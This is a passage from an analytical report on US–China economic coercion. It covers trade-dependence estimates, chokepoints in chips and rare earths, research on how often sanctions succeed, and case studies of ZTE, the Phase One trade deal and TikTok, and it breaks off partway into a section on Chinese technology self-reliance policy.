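A break between the United States and China would reduce China's output by 1.37% and US output by 0.56%. About three-fifths of China's loss would come from lost sales, especially of consumer goods to American households, while most of the American loss would come from producers losing access to inputs they need. The relationship is less lopsided than most. China's percentage loss would be about two and a half times that of the United States, whereas in the median pair the weaker side's loss is more than four times the stronger side's. The United States is the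 stronger side in all 79 of its relationships, and China is the stronger side in all of its relationships except the one with the United States.

The study then compares these estimates with 45 decisions to restrict trade between 1998 and 2022, recalculating the balance of power for the time of each decision. The government or coalition that started the coercion was the stronger side in 32 of 36 cases. In the median case, the target would have borne 94% of the two sides' combined losses. In a larger database of sanctions, the stronger side imposed them in 170 of 185 episodes.

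The United States and China started 17 of the 36 cases, and they are stronger than almost every other country. It was less predictable that the other countries would target weaker ones, but they did so in 16 of their 19 cases. This pattern shows whom governments choose to coerce, but not whether the coercion worked.

Retaliation looks different, though the sample is small. The retaliating side was the stronger one in only three of nine cases, all of them Russian measures against smaller members of a coalition that had sanctioned Russia. In the other six, including China's retaliation in 2018, the weaker side retaliated. Kranz's formula suggests why retaliation can make sense for the weaker side. If China can raise the American loss in the first example from 6 to 9, it concedes 0.5 instead of 2, even though it remains the more vulnerable side.

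The study's main weakness when applied to the US–China contest is that it treats all sellers within an industry as interchangeable. Because it has only 50 industries, it counts a heat-resistant magnet as replaceable by very different products, so a chokepoint in a small market has little effect on the results. This helps explain how the United States could come out ahead in the simulation and still make concessions over Chinese minerals in 2025.

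### American and Chinese chokepoints compared

The United States' strongest position is in chipmaking equipment, but that position depends on allies, above all the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Buyers of older lithography machines can also turn to the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues find that China's power over other countries comes overwhelmingly from trade in goods, whereas American power also comes from financial services. The United States and its partners supply more than 80 or 90% of those services in many countries.

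China's mineral refineries are on its own territory, so its commerce ministry can restrict their exports without persuading an ally. Besides refined rare earths, China is a leading supplier of several other materials. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) gives US Geological Survey estimates for 2025:

- Gallium: 99% of primary production at low purity
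- Natural graphite: about 80% of output
- Antimony: 36% of mine output

China also leads the world in producing and exporting germanium metal. Its shares of gallium and refined magnet rare earths are both above 90%, and at that level a small alternative supplier would remove much of its bargaining power. China's hold on antimony is weaker because other countries mine nearly two-thirds of it, although any foreign ore refined in China strengthens that hold.

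Replacement times are much less certain than market shares because they depend on how much governments will spend and what quality buyers will accept. ASML spent roughly two decades developing extreme-ultraviolet lithography before chipmakers adopted it for mass production around 2019, so by that standard a Chinese replacement within a decade would be quick. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the method works, but they also have to replace ASML's specialised suppliers of mirrors and light sources.

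Rare earths are technically easier, but Japan's experience suggests that replacing China as a supplier is also slow. Japan began looking for other suppliers after China disrupted shipments in 2010, but more than a decade later it still bought over half of its rare earths from China. A country that needs rare earths only for its weapons could replace Chinese supplies sooner than one that wants to supply its whole car industry. Gallium is probably the quickest of these to replace, within a few years. It is a by-product of refining bauxite for aluminium, and Germany and several other countries produced it until the 2010s.

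China's chokepoints may take less time to replace than those used against it, but they can do damage sooner. Factories use up magnets and metals continuously, so a cut-off stops production once stocks run out. A chip factory denied new lithography machines can keep running its existing ones as long as it can get parts and maintenance. It mainly loses the ability to expand and to make more advanced chips. This difference in timing favours China in a negotiation lasting weeks or months.

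Using a chokepoint also gives the other side a reason to become less dependent on it. Clayton and colleagues find from company statements that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing research and development at home.

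## How often economic pressure wins concessions

A government with leverage over another may still not get what it demands. Estimates of how often economic pressure succeeds range from about 4% to about 40% of cases. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as success and which cases to include.

### Counting the successes

The best-known estimate is that sanctions succeed about one time in three. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 sanctions episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. They split some episodes that had several targets, aims or phases, giving 204 cases. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government achieved its aim, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By that standard, 70 of the 204 cases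 (34%) succeeded.

Two Indian cases fall on either side of the cutoff for success. In 1989 India put economic pressure on Nepal over its ties with China. It got part of what it wanted, and the sanctions helped substantially, so the case scored 3 × 3 = 9, just enough to count as a success. In 1948 India achieved its whole aim against the princely state of Hyderabad, which it absorbed, but mainly by sending in troops. That case scored 4 × 2 = 8, so it counts as a failure.

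The success rate depends heavily on the size of the demand.

| Aim of the sanctions | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Weakening the target's military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |

Releasing a political prisoner is a modest change in this scheme, and a promise to buy more soybeans would be too. A demand can count as major if the target takes it more seriously than the coercer does, so the American demand that China reform its state-driven economy would probably belong in the 30% group.

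Robert Pape checked an earlier edition of the book case by case. That edition listed 40 successes among 115 cases, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. Pape accepted a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the demand, had done so after sanctions were threatened or used, and no other explanation was more convincing. Only five of the 40 passed, about 4% of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force and found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession. He ruled out six because they did not meet his definition of sanctions, and thought the last three were impossible to settle.

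Kimberly Elliott, a co-author of the book, replied in 1998 that Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace military force, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions helped governments achieve their aims, alone or alongside other measures. Hufbauer and colleagues keep that lower standard in the 2007 edition, where a case can count as a success even if sanctions did not determine the outcome. They give the Allied measures against Germany in each world war 12 points out of 16, although armies decided both wars.

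Elliott's reply is persuasive for cases such as South Africa, where sanctions, capital flight and a powerful domestic opposition all helped to end apartheid. Pape's test tends to exclude a case once another cause looks stronger, even if sanctions made a difference. But Pape's question is more relevant to US–China competition, because neither Washington nor Beijing has used force over chips or tariffs, and successes that depended on armies are a poor guide to what their economic measures can achieve.

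CNAS (2019), the think tank where Kilcrease works, summarised the academic consensus more generously. It put the chance of some meaningful change in behaviour at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20% for most narrowly targeted ones. A small change could meet that standard, whereas Pape required a significant concession.

All these figures rest on researchers' judgment. Elliott warns in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the data are qualitative, that the cases differ greatly and that the statistical models omit important factors. The models score below 0.25 on a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect.

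### Threats that work leave no sanctions to count

Counting only imposed sanctions can understate how often economic pressure works, because governments often threaten sanctions first, and the targets most willing to concede give in to the threat. Suppose a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes. In 40 of them, the target expects sanctions to do it more harm than complying would, so it gives in and no sanctions are imposed. The other 60 targets refuse, either because they can withstand sanctions or because they doubt the threat. The government imposes sanctions on all 60, and 12 eventually give in. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 20% (12 of 60), but pressure worked in 52 of the 100 disputes.

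Hufbauer and colleagues do include some threats, such as the one that followed a coup in Ecuador in 2000. Political scientists built a larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), partly to deal with this problem. It covers about 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005 and records threats whether or not the government carried them out. Targets in the TIES data concede more often at the threat stage than after sanctions begin, as the selection argument implies.

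The TIES data also include many ordinary trade disputes, which may be easier to settle than demands about national security. The success rate depends partly on whether negotiated settlements, in which both sides may give something up, count as successes. If they do, the Busan truce of October 2025 would probably be a success for both the United States and China, but under a stricter definition it would be a success for neither.

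Other selection effects make economic pressure look more effective than it is. Bhattathiripad and Veetil found that governments tend to choose weaker targets, so their average success rate is probably higher than their success rate against equals. Threats are also less likely to succeed when targets doubt them. Kilcrease reports that President Trump imposes only about a quarter of the tariffs he proposes, which gives targets some reason to wait.

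Successful deterrence is the hardest result to record. If American officials drop a planned chip control because they fear losing rare earths, Chinese pressure has worked, but there may be no public threat for a researcher to find. Kilcrease expects such restraint because China's retaliation in 2025 made new controls riskier for Washington. Sanctions can also affect later disputes. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Petrescu, which found that sanctions against one side in a military conflict modestly reduced the chance that it, or countries in a similar position, would enter another conflict within five years.

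### Why rivals concede least

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner offered a different explanation for the poor record of sanctions. He argued that governments judge a concession partly by their "conflict expectations", meaning how much future conflict they expect with the same opponent.

A rival may refuse a concession that a friendly country would make, even if sanctions would hurt both equally, because the rival also has to consider the next dispute. The concession may give its opponent resources or technology, and giving way may invite new demands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target would lose 10 from sanctions and 7 from the concession itself. A friendly country concedes and loses 3 less. A rival that expects to lose another 5 in later disputes would lose 12 by conceding, so it refuses.

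A government is also more willing to impose sanctions when it expects future conflict with the target. If it would lose 4 from sanctions and the target would lose 10, it has good reason to avoid them in a dispute with an ally. It may accept the loss against a rival, because the rival ends up relatively weaker. Drezner's paradox is that governments are therefore most willing to sanction the opponents least likely to concede, and reluctant to sanction allies, who would concede more readily.

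The figures from Hufbauer and colleagues fit this argument. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases when the two governments' prior relations were cordial, 33% when they were neutral and 19% when they were antagonistic. Of the nine successes against antagonists, seven involved military force or the threat of it. In the mid-1970s, mild American pressure made South Korea and Taiwan, both allies, give up plans for nuclear reprocessing plants. Much harsher sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

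However, friendly countries also tend to trade more with the coercer, so they may concede because they have more to lose. When Hufbauer and colleagues allowed for other factors, they found only modest support for the idea that good relations make success more likely.

For China, Drezner's argument predicts heavy American pressure and small concessions. Beijing would refuse demands that would weaken it in later disputes, such as ending support for its chip industry. It would prefer concessions it can reverse, such as buying American crops or suspending its own retaliation. It would also hold out longer than the economic damage alone would suggest.

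Older cases support the same conclusion. Hufbauer and colleagues score the Western embargo of 1949 on China at 2 out of 16, and Soviet pressure in the 1960s and an American campaign that began in 1991 at 4 each. The embargo was more an attempt to weaken China than to bargain with it, so its low score is weaker evidence for Drezner's argument. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, informed officials had little hope that the mild US sanctions after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 would change Chinese policy. The sanctions may have satisfied an outraged public, but the scoring system does not count that.

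Drezner's argument that rivals are harder to coerce also applies to the United States when China is the coercer. Washington's suspension of the affiliates rule in 2025 fits this argument poorly, because the US government conceded to its main rival within weeks. But the United States can reimpose the rule, and refusing to concede would have risked shortages across its civilian and defence industries. A rival can still concede when it would otherwise face a large enough loss.

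### Twenty American campaigns

Unlike the older datasets, the 2026 study by Kilcrease covers the present contest with China. She compares 20 American campaigns, from the embargo on Cuba to the tariffs of Trump's second term, and rates each by whether the United States achieved its stated goal. Five are successes, six are mixed and nine are failures. Separately, she assesses each campaign against 11 conditions that specialists often associate with effective pressure:

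- Strategy: clear and realistic goals, and the backing of military force
- Design and execution: an effective chokepoint, relief if the target changes course, an effect on its leaders' political incentives, agreement among allies, cooperation from other countries, and adequate resources and enforcement
- Durability: international legitimacy, tolerable costs to the US economy, and no lasting damage to American leverage

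The overall rating is not a sum of the 11 assessments, because a well-designed campaign can fail and the United States can reach its goal by other means. Kilcrease rates the pressure on Venezuela a failure before 2025 but mixed afterwards, mainly because US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. Pape would have attributed that improvement to military force rather than economic pressure.

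The ratings are her own judgment, which she checked with other specialists. She chose the cases to include a range of outcomes, so five successes in 20 is not an estimate of how often American pressure works. One of the five successes, the AI chip controls, is technology denial. The other four are the campaigns against apartheid in South Africa, Libya's weapons programmes, Libya's support for terrorism, and Iran's nuclear programme before the 2015 deal. She rated none of the five tariff campaigns a success.

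The relief on offer helps to explain the difference. Iran could get relief by accepting limits on its nuclear programme, while the Biden administration's terms for Venezuela would have led to Maduro losing power. Maduro accepted talks and made some promises about elections, then held a fraudulent vote. Congress wrote the Cuba embargo into law in the 1990s, so presidents had little relief to offer even when they wanted to negotiate.

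Control over supply mattered too. Western governments coordinated their export controls on Russia unusually well after 2022, but ordinary chips pass through so many distributors that Russia kept obtaining them, often through China. The controls on advanced AI chips had a better chance because a few American and allied firms dominate the technology. China has weakened several other American campaigns by trading with their targets. Kilcrease finds that China cooperated substantially only in the run-up to the Iran deal, when it shared the American goal. Washington cannot count on that help in a campaign against China itself.

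Drezner's argument partly explains the mixed results of the tariffs on allies. The European Union accepted a lopsided trade deal in 2025, in part to keep the United States committed to NATO and Ukraine. Close relations made some economic concessions easier to obtain, but Denmark did not agree to sell Greenland, and Canada retaliated against US tariffs. Repeated threats may also have led allied governments to expect more conflict, and so to value resistance more.

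Kilcrease finds that Chinese companies have been unable since 2020 to reproduce the most advanced technologies covered by the AI chip controls. The success she sees in the controls is therefore in denying China technology, not in winning concessions.

The rating depends on what is compared, and the controls might look less effective if judged by the gap between the two countries' AI models rather than between their chip factories. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that the controls should have made nearly impossible to produce, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that seemed comparable to leading American ones. Kilcrease answers that both companies would probably have advanced faster with free access to Western technology. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Smuggling also limits the controls' effect. One illegal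 shipment of AI chips can be worth more than twice the annual enforcement budget of the bureau that polices the controls.

She rates the tariffs of 2018–2025 as mixed. Their original aim was to change Chinese trade practices, and the United States imposed duties of 7.5% to 25% on more than $350 billion of goods, about half of the trade between the two countries. In a 2024 review, the US government called the resulting changes "superficial". The tariffs were more effective in getting companies to move supply chains out of China, which the administration also wanted. This counts towards the mixed rating but is not a concession, because Beijing did not have to do anything. Judged by concessions alone, the campaign looks closer to a failure, although China did sign the Phase One agreement and the pandemic disrupted trade soon afterwards.

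The tariff campaign that began in 2025 had more goals, including action against fentanyl, a smaller trade deficit and fewer barriers to American exports. Kilcrease considers it a failure because China retaliated and the talks that followed were mostly about removing measures the two sides had just imposed. China promised cooperation in return for a lower fentanyl tariff, but she thinks the promise was too vague to improve much on what earlier administrations had obtained. The talks no longer covered China's state-driven economic model.

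Trump's officials could reply that the US trade deficit with China, which they aimed to reduce, shrank by 22% in 2025. Kilcrease attributes the fall to Chinese goods going to other markets, since China's trade surplus with the world reached a record. Whether the campaign failed on this point depends on whether the goal was to buy less from China or to change how its economy works. Chinese officials could accept her verdict and add that their own pressure succeeded, because Washington lowered tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule. Her study rates only American campaigns, so it does not cover Chinese pressure.

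### Two economies of similar size

The United States and China are much closer in economic size than the typical pair of countries behind these averages. In the data from Hufbauer and colleagues, the coercer's economy was larger than the target's in all but 16 cases, and more than 100 times as large in half the cases. The US economy is less than twice the size of China's at market exchange rates. Hufbauer and colleagues call the expected outcome "indeterminate" when rivals are of equal size and care equally about a dispute. If the target cares more, they expect the pressure to fail.

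About a third of sanctions succeeded even when the coercer's economy was less than ten times the size of the target's. Some of those coercers controlled something the target badly needed. Arab oil exporters pressured the United States in 1973, and Washington threatened Britain's access to credit during the Suez crisis of 1956. In the 1990s China persuaded France to stop selling arms to Taiwan, although China's economy was only a third the size of France's. The United States has similar leverage over China through chips, as China does over the United States through rare earths.

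The economic damage may be too small to force major concessions without such a chokepoint. Excluding the extreme case of Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national income, while failed ones cost 1.6%. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulation, a near-total break in trade with the United States cost China less than either figure. The measures are not identical, but the comparison suggests that even such a break would strain China no more than a typical failed sanction strained its target.

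Advice based on smaller targets may also be misleading when applied to China. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend imposing sanctions at full strength from the start, whereas Kilcrease warns that too much pressure can harden a target's resolve. The US tariffs of April 2025 came close to full strength, and China responded with tariffs on a similar scale. A country with a hundredth of the coercer's income could not have imposed such high costs in return.

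Base rates give no reason to expect that tariffs will make China abandon a central economic policy, though they suggest that specific, limited requests have better odds. They do not provide a reliable probability for the next negotiation. Modest demands succeeded in 68% of cases where the two governments had neutral relations beforehand and 13% where they were antagonists. Hufbauer and colleagues classed US–China relations as neutral at the start of the 1991 dispute, but many officials in both capitals would now call them antagonistic. The 13% comes from only eight cases, with one success, a British dispute with the Soviet Union in 1933.

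## What China conceded under US pressure: ZTE, the Phase One agreement and TikTok

Three cases show more directly than such averages how China responds to American pressure. In each, the United States made a demand, threatened a penalty and reached a settlement. The telecoms company ZTE paid fines and replaced its managers to regain access to American parts. The Chinese government signed the Phase One trade agreement during a tariff war. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, accepted a minority stake in a new company that runs much of the app in the United States.

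### ZTE

In 2018 ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, relied on American suppliers for an estimated 25 to 30% of its components, according to the legal website JD Supra. These included Qualcomm chips and Corning glass for its phones.

The Commerce Department had put ZTE on the Entity List in 2016 for violating US sanctions on Iran, and the company settled the case a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* puts the agreed penalty at $1.19 billion. The settlement also included a "denial order", a ban on supplying ZTE with any US goods or technology. The department suspended the ban on condition that ZTE kept its promises.

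ZTE broke its settlement with the US Commerce Department. It was supposed to discipline the employees responsible for its export violations, but the law firm Thompson Hine (2018) reports that it gave them bonuses instead. On 15 April 2018 the department activated the suspended ban on US exports to ZTE. The ban covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). Within a month, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations.

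President Trump then spoke to Xi Jinping by phone, and the Commerce Department negotiated a second settlement. Kilcrease cites reports that Trump wanted to ease tensions while he pursued a trade deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave ZTE 60 days to pay $1 billion. ZTE also had to put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the department. The department lifted the ban in July 2018.

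The pressure worked on ZTE. The company had ignored part of its first settlement while the ban was only a threat, but accepted much harsher terms once the ban took effect, so the ban very likely caused the change. The demand was specific, and ZTE could survive by meeting it. The result has also lasted. ZTE remains bound by the second settlement, and Kilcrease finds that the United States has not put it back on the Entity List.

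The Chinese government, however, did not change any policy. Xi persuaded Trump to soften a penalty that Trump's own officials had imposed on ZTE for breaking the law. Some American senators tried to restore the ban, but Congress settled for stopping federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment. The episode gave Beijing some reason to think that a president might trade away an export restriction during wider talks.

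### Huawei and the detained Canadians

Huawei faced similar accusations over Iran, but the US government never offered it terms like ZTE's. Although a company can petition to leave the Entity List, Washington did not name a fine, management change or inspections that would get Huawei removed. Trump suggested in May 2019 that a trade deal might include Huawei, while other officials described the company as a security threat that no deal could resolve.

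The dispute had already drawn in Canada. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, as she changed planes in Vancouver. US prosecutors wanted her extradited on charges of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat, and Michael Spavor, a businessman, and accused them of spying. Kilcrease calls the spying charges a sham and the detentions retaliation for Meng's arrest. Chinese officials denied that the cases were linked and described Meng's arrest as political persecution.

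If the detentions were retaliation, China was using compellence, though through imprisonment rather than economic pressure. The Canadian government refused to halt the extradition case, which continued for nearly three years. In September 2021 Meng admitted making false statements, without pleading guilty, under an agreement with US prosecutors, and flew home. China released Kovrig and Spavor the same day. The Chinese government got Meng back, but only after a long delay and her acceptance of part of the American account. It is unclear how much the detentions influenced the prosecutors, because the US Justice Department often settles corporate cases this way.

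The US campaign against Huawei changed the policies of American allies more than those of China. Allied governments had been reluctant to remove the company's equipment from their networks, partly because there were few other suppliers. Kilcrease finds that the US decision to put Huawei on the Entity List persuaded some of them to do so by raising doubts about whether the company could stay in business. Huawei lost sales in rich countries, but it kept its share of the world telecoms market by selling more in China and the developing world, with heavy support from the Chinese government.

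The contrast between ZTE and Huawei suggests that a company is more likely to comply when it knows what would end the punishment. But Huawei was also larger, designed many of its own chips and mattered more to China's technological plans, so it might have refused terms like ZTE's even if Washington had offered them.

### Tariffs and the Phase One agreement

In the tariff war of 2018–2020, the United States demanded that the Chinese government protect intellectual property, open its markets and stop forcing foreign companies to hand over technology. Trump also wanted a smaller trade deficit. The United States imposed its tariffs in four rounds.

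| Start of tariff | Chinese goods covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | $34 billion | 25% |
| August 2018 | $16 billion | 25% |
| September 2018 | $200 billion | 10%, raised to 25% in May 2019 |
| September 2019 | About $120 billion | 15%, cut to 7.5% in February 2020 |

According to Kilcrease, China retaliated on about a third of the American scale because it imported much less from the United States. It chose politically sensitive targets, such as soybeans.

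The two governments nearly reached a broad agreement in spring 2019, but the talks broke down in May. American officials said China had gone back on promises to write its reforms into law. Liu He, China's chief negotiator, said the remaining disputes were over removing the tariffs, the size of the purchases and the balance of the text. Trump then raised the tariff on the $200 billion of goods to 25%.

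The Phase One agreement, signed in January 2020, was narrower. China promised to buy more American goods and services and to change its laws and economic practices on intellectual property, technology transfer, financial services, currency and farm trade. In return, the United States cancelled a round of tariffs planned for December 2019 and halved those it had imposed in September 2019. It kept the remaining tariffs as leverage for a second agreement, which the two governments never reached.

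In the Phase One agreement, China committed to buying $502.4 billion of US exports over 2020 and 2021, $200 billion more than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57% of the total, as The Wire China (2022) reports. That was $13.6 billion less than the $302.4 billion it would have bought at the 2017 rate. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, reported this result in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022).

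The pandemic, which began within weeks of the signing, explains part of the shortfall. For example, Chinese tourists and students stayed at home, and their spending in the United States would have counted towards the services target. But Bown told The Diplomat (2022) that the target was "unrealistic from the start", so even a willing buyer would have struggled to meet it.

China did better on farm goods, reaching 83% of the target, according to Mullen in *US-China trade deal a 'historic failure'*. The target was far above the 2017 level, so China bought roughly $20 billion more over the two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because Chinese farmers needed more feed to rebuild their pig herds after an outbreak of African swine fever.

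A comparison with 2017 also leaves out the tariff war's effect on trade. FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal* cites Bown's estimate that US exports to China would have been 19% higher without the tariff war and the agreement. If the estimate is right, the campaign reduced the exports that the purchase commitments were meant to increase. China's retaliatory tariffs had made American goods more expensive, and Chinese buyers had found other suppliers.

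The structural commitments are harder to judge because compliance can't be measured with a single number. China could cite its Foreign Investment Law, which took effect two weeks before the signing and forbids officials from forcing foreign investors to transfer technology. China also removed limits on foreign ownership of securities firms and life insurers in 2020. These were real legal changes, but China had begun planning the financial opening before the tariff war, so the agreement probably sped up that opening more than it caused it.

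Officials can still press a company informally after the law forbids it. The US government's 2024 review called China's changes superficial and found no "systematic and sustained response" to the original complaints. The review was partly a case for keeping the tariffs, so the government had reason to stress what China had not done. Kilcrease, who had less at stake, also finds little evidence that China carried out the harder structural commitments.

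The agreement had no independent judge to settle such disagreements. Senior officials were to discuss complaints, and if they failed to agree, the complaining side could impose new tariffs. The Biden administration did not use this power over the missed purchases, though it kept the existing tariffs. Bown pointed out that leaving the agreement in place gave the new administration time to appoint its trade team and repair relations with allies before settling on a China policy.

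The tariffs won few concessions by a strict standard. China signed an agreement it would probably not have signed without them, and it may have bought more crops as a result. But its total purchases did not rise, and the US government's main complaints about China's economic system remained.

### TikTok

The TikTok dispute began with a US demand that ByteDance sell the app's US business. American officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain data on American users or use the app's recommendation algorithm to influence which videos they saw. TikTok denied both accusations. The algorithm, which selects videos for each user, is the main reason for the app's success.

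In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to give up its American operations and threatened to ban TikTok. Two weeks after the divestment order, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of controlled exports. The rule named no company, but it meant that ByteDance could not transfer its algorithm to an American buyer without a Chinese licence, so a sale now needed approval from both governments. American courts blocked the ban, and the Biden administration dropped it in 2021.

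To avoid selling TikTok, ByteDance proposed Project Texas, under which it would store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code. Congress was not satisfied, and in 2024 it passed a law that would ban TikTok from January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. The law also ruled out any continuing "operational relationship", including cooperation on the algorithm. When the deadline came, ByteDance took the app offline for a few hours. After returning to office, Trump postponed enforcement four times while negotiations continued.

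The two governments agreed on a framework for TikTok in Madrid in September 2025. Wang Jingtao, a Chinese internet regulator, said it would involve outside management of American user data and a licence to use the algorithm (CGTN, *China, U.S. reach basic framework consensus on resolving issues related to TikTok*, 2025). China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, said his government had agreed because the arrangement served both countries. An investor quoted by the Financial Times said Beijing's bottom line was a "licensing deal" (cited in Internet Governance Project, 2025).

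The TikTok deal closed in January 2026, and a new joint venture took over content moderation, app security and the storage of American users' data. ByteDance holds 19.9% of the venture, and Silver Lake, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each (Silver Lake, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*). Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold another 30.1% (Leerssen 2026, *Should Europe Replicate the US TikTok Deal?*). ByteDance and its earlier backers therefore together hold half of the venture, although many of those backers are American.

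ByteDance kept ownership of TikTok's algorithm. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told staff in December 2025 that ByteDance would retain the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). A later Congressional Research Service analysis, summarised by Legis1, also describes the venture as licensing a copy. The venture retrains the algorithm on American data and runs it on Oracle's servers, so Americans control its daily operation in the United States but do not own it.

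ByteDance also kept much of the business. Its own TikTok companies still run e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States. In *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, Gordon (2026) suggests that the venture's limited role may explain its low price of about $14 billion. Gordon also cites a Bloomberg report that the licence fee could take up to half of the venture's US profits.

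Whether these terms satisfy the 2024 law is disputed. Trump (2025) ruled in *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* that they did, because the venture would control the algorithm's operation and ByteDance would own less than 20%. Senator Edward Markey (2026) argues that the licence is the kind of continuing relationship Congress meant to end. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would continue to oversee it, since ByteDance could influence the app through future updates. Markey also cites official estimates that TikTok's algorithms run to two billion lines of code and would take three years to review. Leerssen found in November 2026 that important details of the arrangement were still secret.

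The threat of a ban in the 2024 law mainly added a transfer of ownership to what ByteDance had already offered. Gordon finds that the final arrangement otherwise largely follows Project Texas, including the data storage and code inspections that ByteDance had volunteered under earlier American pressure. TikTok's response to a European proposal makes it more likely that the legal threat mattered. In November 2026 the German and Austrian governments announced a plan for investors to buy most of TikTok's European business, and TikTok dismissed it as "nonsense". Leerssen notes that Europe has no equivalent law to force a sale.

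The wider trade negotiations may also have helped produce the TikTok deal. In Madrid the Chinese delegation discussed TikTok alongside lower barriers to investment, and it had reason to settle a dispute that mattered to Trump. Trump had repeatedly delayed the ban, which weakened the threat and makes it less likely that the threat alone produced the deal.

The deal has held so far, and in August 2026 the White House also lifted restrictions on using TikTok on federal government devices, according to Huang in *TikTok parent's revenue grows as AI spending pressures profits*. ByteDance's revenue rose more than 30% in the first half of the year, helped by the international advertising and e-commerce businesses it had kept. But the dispute continues in Congress, where a House committee plans to question TikTok on 15 December 2026 about possible Chinese influence over the algorithm, according to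 Kommersant's *The Information*.

### What China gives up and what it keeps

The three settlements are consistent with China giving way on individual firms, purchases and one-off deals but not on industrial policy. Phase One is the best test of this pattern because the United States asked for both purchases and economic reforms in the same negotiation. China accepted precise targets for purchases and vaguer language on much of the rest. But it missed the purchase targets by a wide margin, so the pattern is a better guide to what China will agree to than to what it will carry out.

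China limited its concessions even in the TikTok deal, which concerned a single company. It let ByteDance sell shares and hand over American data, but not transfer ownership of the algorithm. ZTE likewise gave up money and managers but kept its technology. China seems more willing to give up money and shares or buy crops than to give up technology or control over its economic policy. This fits Drezner's argument about concessions to rivals.

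China has sometimes changed national policy as well. In May 2019 it put all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control, as Xi had promised Trump when they met the previous December. This was a real regulatory concession during the tariff war, although it did not stop the trade in the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The financial opening of 2020 was also broader than a single deal. Neither change required China to give up its support for advanced industries, and foreign investment in finance suited the government's own plans.

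China's clearest change on industrial policy was in its language. Officials stopped promoting "Made in China 2025", a plan to lead the world in advanced manufacturing, after it became a main target of American complaints. The government continued to support the same industries.

It is less certain that China would refuse a better offer. In 2020 the United States gave only partial tariff relief, so the negotiations did not show what China would have conceded to have all the tariffs removed. Washington later stopped raising industrial policy, so the evidence that China will not bargain over it comes mostly from the negotiations of 2018 to 2020.

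## Self-reliance: how US pressure changed Chinese technology policy

The Chinese government has increased its support for advanced industries since American negotiators asked it to do less. It had wanted to replace foreign chips long before the first US tariffs, but the restrictions on ZTE, Huawei and then China's whole chip industry gave private companies their own reason to buy from Chinese suppliers, which years of subsidies had not done. China now depends less on American technology, but its companies work with weaker hardware because the restrictions kept them from buying the best chips and machines.

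### China's plans before 2018

In 2014 the Chinese government published a national plan for the chip industry and created an investment fund, known as the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan (about $22 billion) to buy stakes in chip companies. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published the following year, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) describes the two plans as the most visible routes by which public money reached the industry. Self-reliance was already a national priority in the five-year plan for 2016–2020, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

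The money bought less than the planners had hoped. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 17% of the chips the country used in 2021, and that more than half of that output came from foreign-owned factories. Chinese phone and server makers had little reason to help a domestic supplier catch up while they could buy better chips from Qualcomm, Intel or Nvidia. Similarly, virtually all Chinese developers of AI chips have used TSMC to make their products at some point, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

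### After ZTE, Huawei and October 2022

The ban on ZTE in April 2018 showed that Washington could stop one of China's largest technology companies within weeks. The next month Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. The Big Fund, China's state semiconductor investment fund, raised a second round of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024.

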